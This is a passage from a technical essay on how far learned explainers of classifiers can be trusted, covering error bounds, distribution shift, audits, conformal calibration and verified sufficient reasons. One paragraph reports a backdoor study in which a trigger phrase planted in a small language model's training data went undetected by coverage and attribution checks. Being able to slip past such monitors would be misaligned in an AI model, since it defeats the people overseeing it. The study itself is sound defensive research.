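The mean error measured in a test is also only an estimate of the true mean. If errors lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence, after 1,000 random tests, that the true mean is at most about 0.039 above the measured one. A measured mean of 0.01 is therefore compatible with a true mean of almost 0.05. Tighter bounds are possible if the errors vary little, but a small sample is likely to miss rare, large errors.

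A tiny average difference can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system that screens simulated bank payments for money laundering. Converting its classifier to another file format changed the scores by an average of 0.00000007. But the alert threshold was only about 0.0004, and the rounding pushed some payments across it. Of 303,129 decisions, 774 changed, and the number of alerts rose by 12 per cent.

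Word rankings are also sensitive to small errors, as the KernelSHAP runs with different random seeds showed.

### When the inputs change

All these figures assume that the inputs in use come from the test distribution. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the test distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability in use. Suppose no input becomes more than $w$ times as common, so that $Q(x)\le w\,P(x)$ for every $x$. If $e(x)$ is the student's error, then

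$$\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x)\;\le\; w\sum_x P(x)\,e(x).$$

The mean error can therefore grow by at most a factor of $w$. Suppose a student has an error of 1 on fond reviews of westerns, which make up 1 per cent of the test distribution, and no error on anything else, so its mean error is 0.01. If a website for fans of westerns starts using the student and these reviews become 20 times as common, the mean error rises to 0.20. The same reasoning applies to failure rates, so a limit of 0.3 per cent becomes 6 per cent. A shift can also reduce the mean error if it makes inputs the student handles well more common.

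For inputs that never occur in the test distribution, $P(x)$ is zero and no finite $w$ exists, so the test results place no limit on the error. For example, a test on film reviews gives no guarantee about restaurant reviews. The four students from 2021 had only in-domain tests. Covert and colleagues found a small gap between training photographs and new ones, but both came from the same collection.

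The bound also assumes that the error on each input stays the same. If a company retrains its classifier, the correct explanations may change even though the inputs do not. The 2021 students take only the text as input, so they would go on explaining the old classifier.

Once developers notice that the inputs have changed, they can run the teacher on a sample of the new inputs and measure the student's error again, but by then users will already have received explanations of some new inputs.

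### Smoothness between tested inputs

A smoothness assumption could turn a finite test into a worst-case guarantee. Suppose that when the input moves by a distance $r$, the student's scores change by at most $L_s r$ and the teacher's by at most $L_t r$. If the student's error at a tested input $x_0$ is $e(x_0)$, then for every other input $x$

$$e(x)\;\le\; e(x_0)+(L_s+L_t)\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert .$$

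If the measured error is 0.01, the two limits add up to 2, and a new input is 0.05 away from a tested one, the error on the new input is at most 0.11. This bound would rule out the student that reverses its scores on untested reviews, if every untested review is close enough to a tested one.

When inputs have many features, a test set cannot include a point close to every possible input. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and every possible input must be within 0.05 of a tested one on each feature, the test set needs ten values per feature, or $10^d$ tests for $d$ features. The census data on which Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP has 12 features, so it would need a trillion tests.

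The limits $L_s$ and $L_t$ are also hard to establish. Measuring how fast the scores change between sampled inputs can reveal steep places but can't rule them out elsewhere, for the same reason that a finite test can't rule out errors. Multiplying together the limits for a network's layers gives a safe limit for the whole network, but it also multiplies the overestimates. If the limit for each of 24 layers is twice as large as necessary, the product is about 17 million times too large, which makes the bound on the error useless. Finding tighter limits takes much more computation as the network grows.

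Some teachers have no such limit. One example is the 20-point version of Integrated Gradients, applied to the model $\max(0, x-½)$ with a baseline of 0. The gradient is 1 at points above ½ and 0 at points below. For the input $x=1$, ten of the 20 points lie above ½, and the score is 0.50. The tenth point lies exactly at ½, so any increase in $x$, however small, moves it above ½ and the score jumps to about 0.55. The exact integral has no such jump.

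For text, smoothness isn't always desirable. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a faithful explanation should then change abruptly.

### What overlapping neighbourhoods can show

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) proves a weaker result that does not need a limit on the target model's slope. It concerns *local approximations*, which explain a prediction with a simple function, usually linear, that should match the target model near the input. LIME fits such a function to fresh samples around each input. Other methods fit all their functions to one shared sample of $m$ real inputs, giving more weight to those near the input being explained. Those functions may match the model well on the shared sample but poorly on other inputs.

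To measure this, Li and colleagues choose an input $x$ and a random point $x'$ near it. They then check how well the function that explains $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$. Averaging the squared error over the shared sample gives a training error, and averaging it over the whole distribution gives a test error. With high probability,

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+O\big(\rho\,R\,\ln m\big).$$

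$R$ measures the complexity of the simple functions and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods of the sampled inputs overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and $\sqrt m$ if none overlap.

For a sample of 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra term is 0.01 when the neighbourhoods coincide, so the test error can't be much larger than the training error. When the neighbourhoods are separate, the term is 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee, because each function is fitted to so little data. Collecting more data does not help in that case. Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, but each simple function must then match more of the target model, so the training error tends to rise.

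The researchers tested this trade-off with neural networks on several regression datasets with few features. At some neighbourhood widths, $\rho$ grew only about as fast as $m^{0.2}$, without a sharp rise in the explanations' error. At that rate, $\rho$ would be about 6 for 10,000 inputs, compared with a maximum of 100. On most datasets, the gap between training and test error also narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened, as the theorem predicts.

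On images, the neighbourhoods used in practice hardly overlap, so the bound becomes trivial. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021), an article about the paper for a wider audience, calls the bounds "prohibitively large" for high-dimensional data.

The theorem holds for any way of assigning a simple function to each input, so it should cover a network that outputs the coefficients of a local linear model. It doesn't cover students of Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, because those scores are not predictions of the target model's output at nearby inputs. The theorem also requires the target model and the neighbourhoods to be fixed beforehand, using separate data. Even where it applies, it limits only the average error, and Li and colleagues point out that it gives no information about the explanation of any particular input.

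### Auditing from the outside

Checking explanations is harder for people who can't run the target model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a company that uses a model to screen job applications and might bias its explanations to make the decisions look fair. An auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, but has no other access to the model. Each explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. The auditor wants to estimate the share of applicants whose rule is wrong too often within its region.

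To check a rule, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in 1,000 of including another applicant from it. Let $\lambda$ be the share of applicants in the smallest region that the explainer uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample size an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. For every auditing method, there is some model and some explainer for which a smaller sample gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe a method that always works with a sample of roughly this size. It splits the applicants into two groups and uses one group to check the explanations given to the other.

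With many features, the regions can be extremely small. In one example, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. The explainer may choose any ball around an input as its region and any linear rule inside it. For an input on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region, or the region contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all inputs. That limit is about one input in 20,000 with 10 dimensions and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

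The spheres are an artificial example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of photographs are just as local, but they argue this informally and do not measure it. Their framework also excludes Shapley values, which do not come with a region or a rule. The difficulty depends on the auditor having limited access to the model. An auditor who can run the model could generate as many inputs inside a region as necessary, although some might be unlike any real applicant. The researchers conclude that auditors need more access, and that groups of users who pool their explanations cannot audit them in high-dimensional settings.

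### A formula for one input and a student for all of them

In one common setting, the error measured on a sample predicts the error on new data very well. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) explain a prediction with a linear formula that has at most five nonzero coefficients. They describe the input with yes-or-no features and create 5,000 variants of it, flipping each feature with a probability of about 0.27. They run the target model on the variants, fit the formula to its outputs, and measure the formula's error on new variants generated in the same way.

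The experiment compared two new fitting methods with LIME on neural networks for 16 tabular datasets, which had between 12 and 1,652 features. In all 48 combinations of dataset and method, the error on new variants was within 0.005 of the error on the original sample. The gap did not grow with the number of features. Each figure is an average over ten explained inputs, so the gap for a single input may have been larger.

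According to the theory in the same paper, one of the new methods would need around 100 billion variants to guarantee a given accuracy on a dataset about income, but in practice its error stopped falling after about 5,000. The worst-case results about auditing may also exaggerate how difficult it is in practice.

Koriche and colleagues fit and test each formula on variants of the same input, drawn from a distribution that they chose and can sample without limit. Li and colleagues had already set this case aside as uninteresting, because with enough fresh samples the fit is bound to carry over to the rest of the neighbourhood. A student, by contrast, may never have seen anything from a new input's neighbourhood, and it explains the input without running the target model. A comparable test for the formulas would be to fit one to variants of one loan applicant and use it to explain the decision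 about another.

Gathering the evidence for each formula also takes 5,000 runs of the target model per explanation, which is the kind of computation that amortization is meant to avoid.

These experiments also include a real example of the shift bound. Someone reading a formula may care mainly about the variants that the formula gives the same answer as the original input. At least one variant in 4.8 is of this kind, so excluding the rest makes each remaining variant at most 4.8 times as common. If the formula gives exactly the right output for the original input, as the two new methods ensure, its mean error on these variants is at most 4.8 times its mean error on all variants. The mean error did not double on any of the 16 datasets.

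This limit does not apply to LIME, because its formulas do not have to give the right output for the original input. On Nomao, a dataset of web records, LIME had a lower average error over all the variants (0.190) than the more exact of the new methods (0.227). But among inputs that the formula treated like the original, the target model's output differed from the original prediction by much more for LIME (an error of 0.405) than for the new method (0.225). A low average error on new variants was therefore a poor guide to the error on this narrower group, even though the variants came from the right distribution.

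### Students that did not match their teachers

If a large enough student, trained for long enough, learned its teacher's function, it would also match the teacher on new inputs. Early evidence on whether this happens came from *knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another network's predictions instead of its explanations. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the student's top answer matched the teacher's. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a small network with plenty of extra training images agreed with its teacher on over 99 per cent of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the best student agreed with its teacher, an ensemble of five networks, on only 86 per cent.

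Students also failed to match single teachers with exactly the same architecture, so a lack of capacity was not the main cause. Enlarging the training set with synthetic images raised agreement with the teacher on test images, but mixing in noise or out-of-distribution images lowered it.

Stanton and colleagues identify optimization as a key reason students fail to match their teachers. In one experiment, they trained a student with the same architecture as its teacher. The two agreed on 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes through the training data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, because the student could have had the teacher's weights, but training did not find it. When the researchers started the student's weights 37.5 per cent of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent, but starting 25 per cent of the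 way was not enough.

Matching the teacher on training images did not guarantee matching it on test images. Larger students trained with ordinary flips and crops agreed with their teachers almost perfectly on the training images, but on at most 84.5 per cent of the test images.

These results are five years old and concern predictions, mostly by image classifiers, although the same paper also reports low agreement on IMDB film reviews. In later experiments with explainers, the students that Covert and colleagues trained did better than their labels, but *DeepFaith*'s objective failed on one ImageNet task, which suggests that optimization can still be an obstacle.

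Accurate classifiers often agree even if neither has imitated the other. If one is right on 95 per cent of images and another on 75 per cent, they must agree on at least 70 per cent. As a control, Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each teacher with students of a different teacher, and often found almost as much agreement as with the teacher's own student. The same control would be useful for explainers.

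For explainers, the equivalent control is a student trained on explanations of a different classifier for the same task. If this student's scores matched the original teacher's almost as well as the original student's do, most of the measured fidelity would come from what the two classifiers have in common, such as the usual meaning of "tormented" in a film review. High fidelity would then be weak evidence that the original student is faithful on inputs the two classifiers handle differently.

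### A test with nothing to rank

A student can also score well because the test is too easy. Abolfadl built a payment system that has to make and explain each decision within 200 milliseconds. Its teacher explains a suspicious payment by searching for the related payments that contributed most to the score, which takes a median of 576 milliseconds. The student takes 2.4 milliseconds. Abolfadl compared the top five payments in the student's and the teacher's rankings for 57 explained cases and found an average overlap of 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1.

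In the median case, however, there was only one related payment to choose from. The student and the teacher both had to list it, so the overlap was 1 whatever the student had learned. The correlation between their rankings was −0.04, which would normally suggest almost no agreement, but the software had recorded a correlation of 0 whenever there was only one item and so no ranking to compare. Abolfadl reports both figures as artefacts and recommends that researchers always publish the number of candidates with such scores.

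This happened because the teacher explained the payments with the highest risk scores, which mostly went to new recipients with almost no payment history. Abolfadl proposes reporting results separately for cases with few candidates and cases with many. Even a perfect result on 57 random cases would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 5 per cent.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the student did in the harder cases. If there are five candidates or fewer and both rankings list all of them, the overlap is always 1. The missing overlap, about 5.5 in total over the 57 cases, must come from cases with more than five candidates. There were at most 28 of these, because the median number of candidates was one, and at least six, because no case can lose more than 1. The average overlap in the cases where the student and the teacher could have disagreed was therefore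 between 0.09 and 0.80.

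## Statistical guarantees for a learned explainer

A developer who cannot make a student accurate on every input can still try to find the inputs it is likely to get wrong. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) flag a student's doubtful explanations and use extra computation only on those.

### Flagging doubtful explanations

The flag depends on an uncertainty score, which can be computed in two ways. *Deep uncertainty* trains the student 20 times with different random seeds, measures how much each feature's score varies across the 20 students, and averages this over the features. *Learned uncertainty* trains another network to predict the squared difference between the student's scores and a sampled explanation.

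Both uncertainty estimates can be misleading. The 20 students learn from the same labels, so they can agree with one another while all repeating the teacher's systematic error. The network that learns to predict uncertainty trains on differences that include the noise in the sampled explanations, so it may also flag inputs where the student is right but the sampling is noisy.

The developer decides what share of inputs should keep the student's explanation, and sets the threshold on a held-out calibration set. To keep 80 per cent, the threshold is the uncertainty score that 80 per cent of the calibration inputs do not exceed. Inputs above it receive a blend of the student's scores $s(x)$ and freshly sampled scores $m(x)$:

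$$\lambda\, s(x)+(1-\lambda)\,m(x).$$

The blend can be more accurate than either part. Suppose the student's squared error is 0.04, the sampled explanation's is 0.06, and the sampling error averages to zero. The best weight on the student is $\lambda=0.6$, and the blend's expected squared error is $0.6^2\times0.04+0.4^2\times0.06=0.024$. In practice nobody knows these errors, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues group the calibration inputs by uncertainty and choose the $\lambda$ that brings each group's blends closest to a second set of sampled explanations.

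They took 4,000 examples from each of four datasets and used a quarter of them for testing. The reference explanations were Shapley values from KernelSHAP, with over 8,000 model runs per text. The table shows the student's mean squared error before any blending. The last column follows from the other two, because the two halves must average to the overall figure.

| Dataset and task | All inputs | More certain half | Less certain half |
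|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News (popularity of articles) | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp (sentiment of reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen (toxic language) | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The flag was very informative on Adult and Toxigen, where the less certain half of the inputs had about eight times the error of the other half. On News, the less certain half had only about 1.6 times the error. For the two text classifiers, choosing inputs by learned uncertainty worked almost as well as choosing them by the student's true errors.

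Using a blend for the most uncertain 20 per cent of inputs improved the worst explanations on all four datasets. On Yelp, word rankings for the worst 4 per cent of inputs were then better than the student's had been for the worst 10 per cent. One Yelp review called a pizza "not amazing on the cheese", and the classifier labelled the review negative. The student wrongly highlighted "Better than" instead of "not amazing". The blend highlighted "not amazing" and reduced the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07. But the Yelp explanations were still poor on average. Their rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to just over 0.3.

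On two of the datasets, the sampled explanations for flagged inputs were less accurate than the student's. Replacing the student's explanations with the sampled ones increased the error, while blending the two reduced it.

The amount of computation depends on how many explanations are blended. Sampling 12 orders for a 100-token text takes about 1,200 model runs, so blending a fifth of the explanations takes about 240 runs per text on average.

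Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the errors for the more certain half come with theoretical guarantees, and they cite earlier work on classifiers that decline to answer. However, the threshold controls only how many inputs keep the student's explanation, so guaranteeing the size of the errors on those inputs requires a further step.

### A bound from held-out errors

*Conformal prediction* turns errors on held-out inputs into a bound on the next error. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version for predictions, which works for a student as follows:

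1. Train the student, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run the teacher and the student on $n$ new inputs and compute the distance $e_i=\lVert s(x_i)-t(x_i)\rVert$ between their scores for each.
3. Choose a coverage level $c$, such as 90 per cent, and sort the distances from smallest to largest. Let $q$ be the distance at position $c(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. Attach $q$ to every new explanation as a bound on its distance from the teacher's.

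The guarantee is

$$P\big(\lVert s(x)-t(x)\rVert\le q\big)\ge c .$$

With 99 calibration errors and 90 per cent coverage, the position is $0.9\times100=90$, so $q$ is the 90th smallest error. To see why this works, add the error on a new input to the other 99. If all 100 inputs come from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is no larger than $q$ exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90 per cent. (Ties can only raise the probability.)

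Suppose the 90th smallest error is 0.12. If the student gives a word a score of 0.30, the bound places the teacher's score between 0.18 and 0.42, so both scores indicate that the word counted in favour of the prediction. If the student's score is 0.05, the teacher's score could be positive or negative.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the student works, but a bad student gets a large $q$. Calibration is also fairly quick, since 99 explanations take about five hours at the 184 seconds each that Yang and colleagues measured. With 99 errors, $q$ is the largest error for 99 per cent coverage, and there is no finite bound for any higher coverage.

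The 90 per cent figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a given set of 99 calibration inputs, the share of new explanations within the bound will usually be between 83 and 95 per cent. With 999 inputs, it will usually be between 88 and 92 per cent.

A single $q$ is too large for easy inputs and too small for hard ones. The developer can instead divide each calibration error by its predicted size and find the 90th smallest ratio. Multiplying that ratio by a new input's predicted error gives the bound for that input. If the ratio is 1.5, predicted errors of 0.02 and 0.10 give bounds of 0.03 and 0.15. Learned uncertainty could supply the predictions, provided its network was not trained on the calibration inputs.

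In *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023) put conformal intervals around the outputs of fast regression models that imitate SHAP, and report that the intervals can be tight. In *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024) bound how similar a whole explanation is to the true Shapley values, so a user can reject the explanation if the similarity is too low.

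### The teacher's own error

To bound a learned explainer's total error, the developer must add the bound on its distance from the teacher to a bound on the teacher's own error. If the bound on the teacher's error holds for 95 per cent of inputs and the bound on the distance for 90 per cent, both bounds are guaranteed to hold for only 85 per cent.

A developer can reduce this problem by calibrating against a better teacher than the one that supplied the training labels. Calibration needs few explanations, so the developer can use far more samples for each. The near-exact Shapley values that Covert and colleagues computed for 100 photographs would be enough for the 99-input example, provided the student had not trained on them. The resulting bound would cover the label bias as well as the imitation error, but it would not show whether Shapley values answer the user's question.

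Another option is to calibrate against the target model itself. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, do this by turning an attribution into a region of the image. For each calibration image, they keep the parts that score above a cut-off, set the rest to a baseline, and find the highest cut-off at which the model still predicts the original class. They then pick a cut-off low enough for 95 per cent of the calibration images and apply it to new images.

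Even random scores would satisfy this guarantee, because the method would then keep most of the image. A smaller region therefore indicates a more informative explainer. In tests of five explainers on six image datasets, FastSHAP generally produced the smallest regions, and KernelSHAP produced much larger ones.

The guarantee is only that, with 95 per cent probability, the region contains a part from which the model predicts the original class. The model may still predict a different class from the whole region, since adding pixels can change its prediction. This may be one reason why regions built from single pixels matched the chosen confidence level less closely than regions built from *superpixels* (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). The calibration also uses only one filling for the rest of the image, whereas a sufficient reason must keep the prediction the same for every possible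 filling.

### Changed inputs and rare groups

The ranking argument works only if the new input and the calibration inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from one distribution meet this condition, but a change in the distribution can break it. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) used January data to calibrate a classifier of Telegram messages for 90 per cent coverage. Its measured coverage fell from 93 per cent in January to 82 per cent by May. Those figures concern predictions, but conformal bounds on explanations rest on the same assumption.

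The condition can fail even if the underlying data never change. Suppose a bank calibrates its student on all payments, but customers ask for explanations only when the bank blocks a payment. The bound then applies to payments overall rather than to the blocked payments that need explaining.

The coverage is also an average over inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients but never for those under 25. Similarly, a student's error could exceed a valid 90 per cent bound on every review of a western.

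If the developer names a group in advance, they can get a coverage guarantee for it by calibrating on that group separately, for example on 99 westerns. Without further assumptions, they cannot get a useful guarantee for every individual input. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, which applies when inputs come from a continuous distribution. If a method guarantees, say, 90 per cent coverage at each input, whatever the distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input.

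A student's calibration set almost never contains the new input, and the teacher's scores could change abruptly close to that input. If the largest possible error is 1, an error of 1 on the new input is therefore always compatible with the calibration data. A bound that holds with 90 per cent probability at every input must then equal 1 at least 90 per cent of the time, which makes it useless.

Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to coverage for every group that makes up at least a given share of the population, and proved that this hardly helps. Guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage for every group of at least 10 per cent takes intervals about as wide as those for 99.5 per cent coverage overall. The conformal method then requires at least 199 calibration inputs, and with exactly 199 the bound is the largest error among them. For every group of at least 1 per cent, the minimum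 is 1,999.

Later methods get closer to individual coverage by adding assumptions or weakening the guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that assumes the calibration scores follow a mixture of distributions.

The impossibility theorem applies to bounds that rely on data about other inputs. Running the teacher on the new input would show how far the student's explanation is from the teacher's, but the student was meant to avoid that computation.

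### Short rules with probabilistic bounds

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, whose work on linear formulas came later, explain a prediction with a short rule, such as "stable income and low debt, therefore approved". The rule uses at most $k$ yes-or-no features of the input. Its error is the probability that the model gives a different answer to a random input $z$ that shares those features:

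$$\epsilon(S)=P\big(f(z)\neq f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big).$$

If the rule's features are a sufficient reason, the error is zero.

To find a rule, the method runs the target model on $m$ random inputs. A constraint solver, which is software that searches for the best solution under stated conditions, then looks for the rule that misclassifies the fewest of them. For this purpose, the rule predicts the original class when its features match and the other class when they don't. The guarantee is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's misclassification rate over all inputs is within $\eta$ of the best possible rate if

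$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\eta^2}\Big(k\ln d+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

For 60 features, rules of at most five features, and $\eta=\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 19,300 model runs per explanation.

A low misclassification rate does not guarantee a good explanation. If each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, a particular combination of values for five features occurs in one input in 32. A rule that is wrong on all of these inputs and right on the rest has a misclassification rate of about 3 per cent, but as an explanation it is wrong for every input with that combination. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for every input, but claim that it holds on average, so that the mean explanation error is at most the best misclassification rate plus $\eta$.

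A small example contradicts even this claim. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features and answers "yes" only when all three are "yes", and a rule may use at most one feature. For seven of the eight possible inputs, the best rule uses no features and always predicts "no". Its misclassification rate and explanation error are both one in eight. For the remaining input, the best rule predicts "yes" whenever one chosen feature is "yes". It misclassifies three of the eight inputs, but all three are among the four that match the rule, so its explanation error is three in four. Averaged over the eight inputs, the explanation error is about 0.20 and the misclassification rate is about 0.16. The published proof treats the rule as fixed while the input varies, but the solver chooses a new rule for each input.

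Testing the finished rule gives a sounder guarantee. The developer generates 1,000 fresh inputs that share the rule's features, runs the target model on them and counts how often the prediction changes. If the prediction never changes, the error of this explanation is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the new data are generated for the specific input being explained. A student could propose the rule in one pass, so the 1,000 runs would take most of the computation.

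Koriche and colleagues used 1,000 samples per explanation to evaluate their rules on neural networks for 25 tabular datasets. With up to five features per rule, the average error was below 20 per cent on 20 of the datasets, but it reached 66 per cent on one about tumours. On every dataset, their rules had a lower error than those from Anchors, a well-known heuristic method, partly because an Anchors rule sometimes gave a different class from the model's prediction.

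The solver had a limit of 60 seconds per explanation. On 16 of the 25 datasets, its average time was about 60 seconds, so it usually ran out of time and returned the best rule it had found. The PAC bound assumes that the solver finds the optimal rule, so the bound did not cover those rules.

### Certifying explanations separately from predictions

In an August 2026 paper, Shakhovska and colleagues argue that tests of a model's predictions cannot show whether it uses the right features. Their proof adds a feature that is always zero in the test data. A model that ignores this feature and one that gives it a large weight make identical predictions on that data, so they have the same accuracy and conformal coverage. In a simulation where the feature later became active, one model was right 82 per cent of the time and the other 41 per cent.

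They therefore propose a second certificate for explanations. It combines a model's attributions into one profile and measures how far that profile has moved from an earlier reference, where 0 means no change. They call a lack of change "fidelity", but an explainer that always misdescribed the model in the same way would pass. The certificate does not measure how closely a student matches its teacher or how faithful an explanation is.

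The certificate also depends on the kind of attribution. The proof uses the model's gradients as the profile, and these reveal the weight on the inactive feature. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero would give that feature a score of zero in both models, because it never differs from the baseline in the test data. A student that reproduced either method perfectly would therefore not detect the weight either.

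Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in the training data of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The phrase eventually let an attacker change the model's answer every time. Coverage on clean data stayed between 88 and 90 per cent, so it did not reveal the trigger, and neither did a profile built with Integrated Gradients. The researchers report this as a limit of their method.

A similar attack on a linear classifier did change the profile. As the attack's success rate rose from 28 to 88 per cent, the change in the profile grew from 0.10 to 0.18, while accuracy on the validation data improved. But the certificate allows a change of up to 0.20, so the compromised classifier would still have passed.

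The part of the proposal most useful for learned explainers is its rule for abstaining. The researchers measure coverage and profile change under different conditions, such as later months and smaller training sets. They call the range in which both are acceptable the *competence envelope*. The system should abstain or refer the case to a person when conditions fall outside that range. Both measurements are necessary because coverage fell mainly as the data drifted, while the profile changed mainly when training data were scarce. The profile change was 0.13 with 4,000 training messages and 0.33 with 300. A service with a learned explainer could follow the same rule by running the teacher whenever inputs fall outside the range on which it calibrated the student.

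The system must first detect that conditions have changed. The researchers built a monitor that needs no correct labels and had the classifiers classify only the 70 per cent of inputs with the lowest estimated risk. The error rate fell from 29 to 23 per cent on Telegram messages and from 32 to 27 per cent on Reddit posts. The monitor itself has no guarantee under drift. The results also cover only prediction errors, so they do not show how well it would detect a student's bad explanations.

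## Explanations with provable properties

Calibration guarantees hold for most inputs, so they can't show that a particular explanation is correct. A proof can, if the explanation is a claim precise enough for software to check, such as the claim that certain features form a sufficient reason.

### Sufficient reasons

Let $f(x)$ be the class that a model predicts for input $x$, and let $R$ be a set of inputs that includes $x$. A set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason for the prediction if

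$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z\in R \text{ with } z_S=x_S .$$

The condition $z_S=x_S$ means $z$ and $x$ have the same values on the features in $S$. $R$ can contain every possible input or only those close to $x$.

The model $f=x_1 \text{ OR } (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)$, whose features are each 0 or 1, outputs 1 at the input $(1,1,0)$.

- $\{x_2\}$ is not sufficient. The input $(0,1,0)$ has the same $x_2$, but its output is 0.
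- $\{x_1,x_2\}$ is sufficient, because $x_1=1$ fixes the output. It is not minimal, because it stays sufficient without $x_2$.
- $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient and minimal. With no features fixed, the output could be 0.

At $(1,1,1)$ there are two minimal reasons, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$. "Minimal" means only that no feature can be dropped, so a minimal reason may not be the smallest one. A user who receives $\{x_1\}$ shouldn't conclude that $x_2$ and $x_3$ were irrelevant.

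Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three kinds of sufficiency. A *robust* sufficient reason meets the definition above, with $R$ containing all inputs within a fixed distance of $x$, and is the only kind that gives a worst-case guarantee over $R$. A *baseline* sufficient reason only has to preserve the prediction for one setting of the other features, such as black pixels. A *probabilistic* sufficient reason has to preserve the prediction with a stated probability when the other features are random, as the short rules of Koriche and colleagues do.

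A robustly sufficient set of features also stays sufficient when more features are added, since fixing more of them leaves fewer inputs that could change the prediction. This property can fail for baseline sufficiency. Suppose a model outputs 1 when $x_1=x_2$ and 0 otherwise, the input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The empty set is sufficient under the baseline definition, because $(0,0)$ also gives 1. Adding $x_1$ to the set gives $(1,0)$, which changes the output to 0.

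### How a solver checks a set

A solver either finds values that satisfy a list of constraints or proves that there are none. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, an engineer writes the model as constraints, fixes the features in the set, and uses the solver to search for an input with a different prediction. For $\{x_2\}$ in the example, the constraints are $x_2=1$ and $f=0$, and the solver returns the counterexample $(0,1,0)$. For $\{x_1\}$, the constraints $x_1=1$ and $f=0$ have no solution, so the set is sufficient.

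Many neural networks consist of neurons that output $\max(0,u)$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of their inputs. Such a neuron is linear on each side of $u=0$. If the solver fixes a side for every neuron, only linear inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. But 24 neurons already have about 17 million combinations of sides.

Solvers for neural networks, called *verifiers*, therefore start by computing limits on each neuron's output over the whole region. Suppose a model predicts "positive" when $2\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$ is above zero. If $x_1$ is fixed at 1 and $x_2$ lies between 0 and 1, the first term is 2 and the second is at most 1. The total is at least 1, which proves that the prediction is "positive" throughout the region without testing individual values of $x_2$. In deeper networks these limits become loose, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. It may run out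 of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

Bassan and colleagues prove how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for a network of this type with $d$ features:

| Kind of sufficiency | Checking one set | Finding the smallest set | Getting within a given factor of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one run of the model | NP-complete | NP-hard for a factor just below $d$ |
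| Probabilistic | estimated by sampling | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard | NP-hard for a factor just below $d$ |
| Robust | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for a factor just below $\sqrt d$ |

NP-hard problems have no known efficient algorithm, and the classes NP$^{\text{PP}}$ and $\Sigma_2^P$ are believed to contain much harder problems. Finding the smallest robust reason is in $\Sigma_2^P$ because it requires searching through the possible sets and, for each set, through all the inputs that might be counterexamples. The last column shows that accepting a nearly smallest set does not make the problem much easier. A factor of $d$ is trivial, since the full set of features is at most $d$ times as large as the smallest non-empty one.

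A minimal reason is much easier to find than the smallest one. The solver starts with all the features and tries to remove each one once, which takes $d$ checks. The result depends on the order in which it tries them. At $(1,1,1)$, a solver that removes $x_1$ first ends with $\{x_2,x_3\}$, although $\{x_1\}$ is smaller.

### Proposing a set and checking it

A learned explainer can guide this search without anyone having to trust it:

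1. The student ranks the features, and the top few become the proposed set.
2. The verifier looks for a counterexample.
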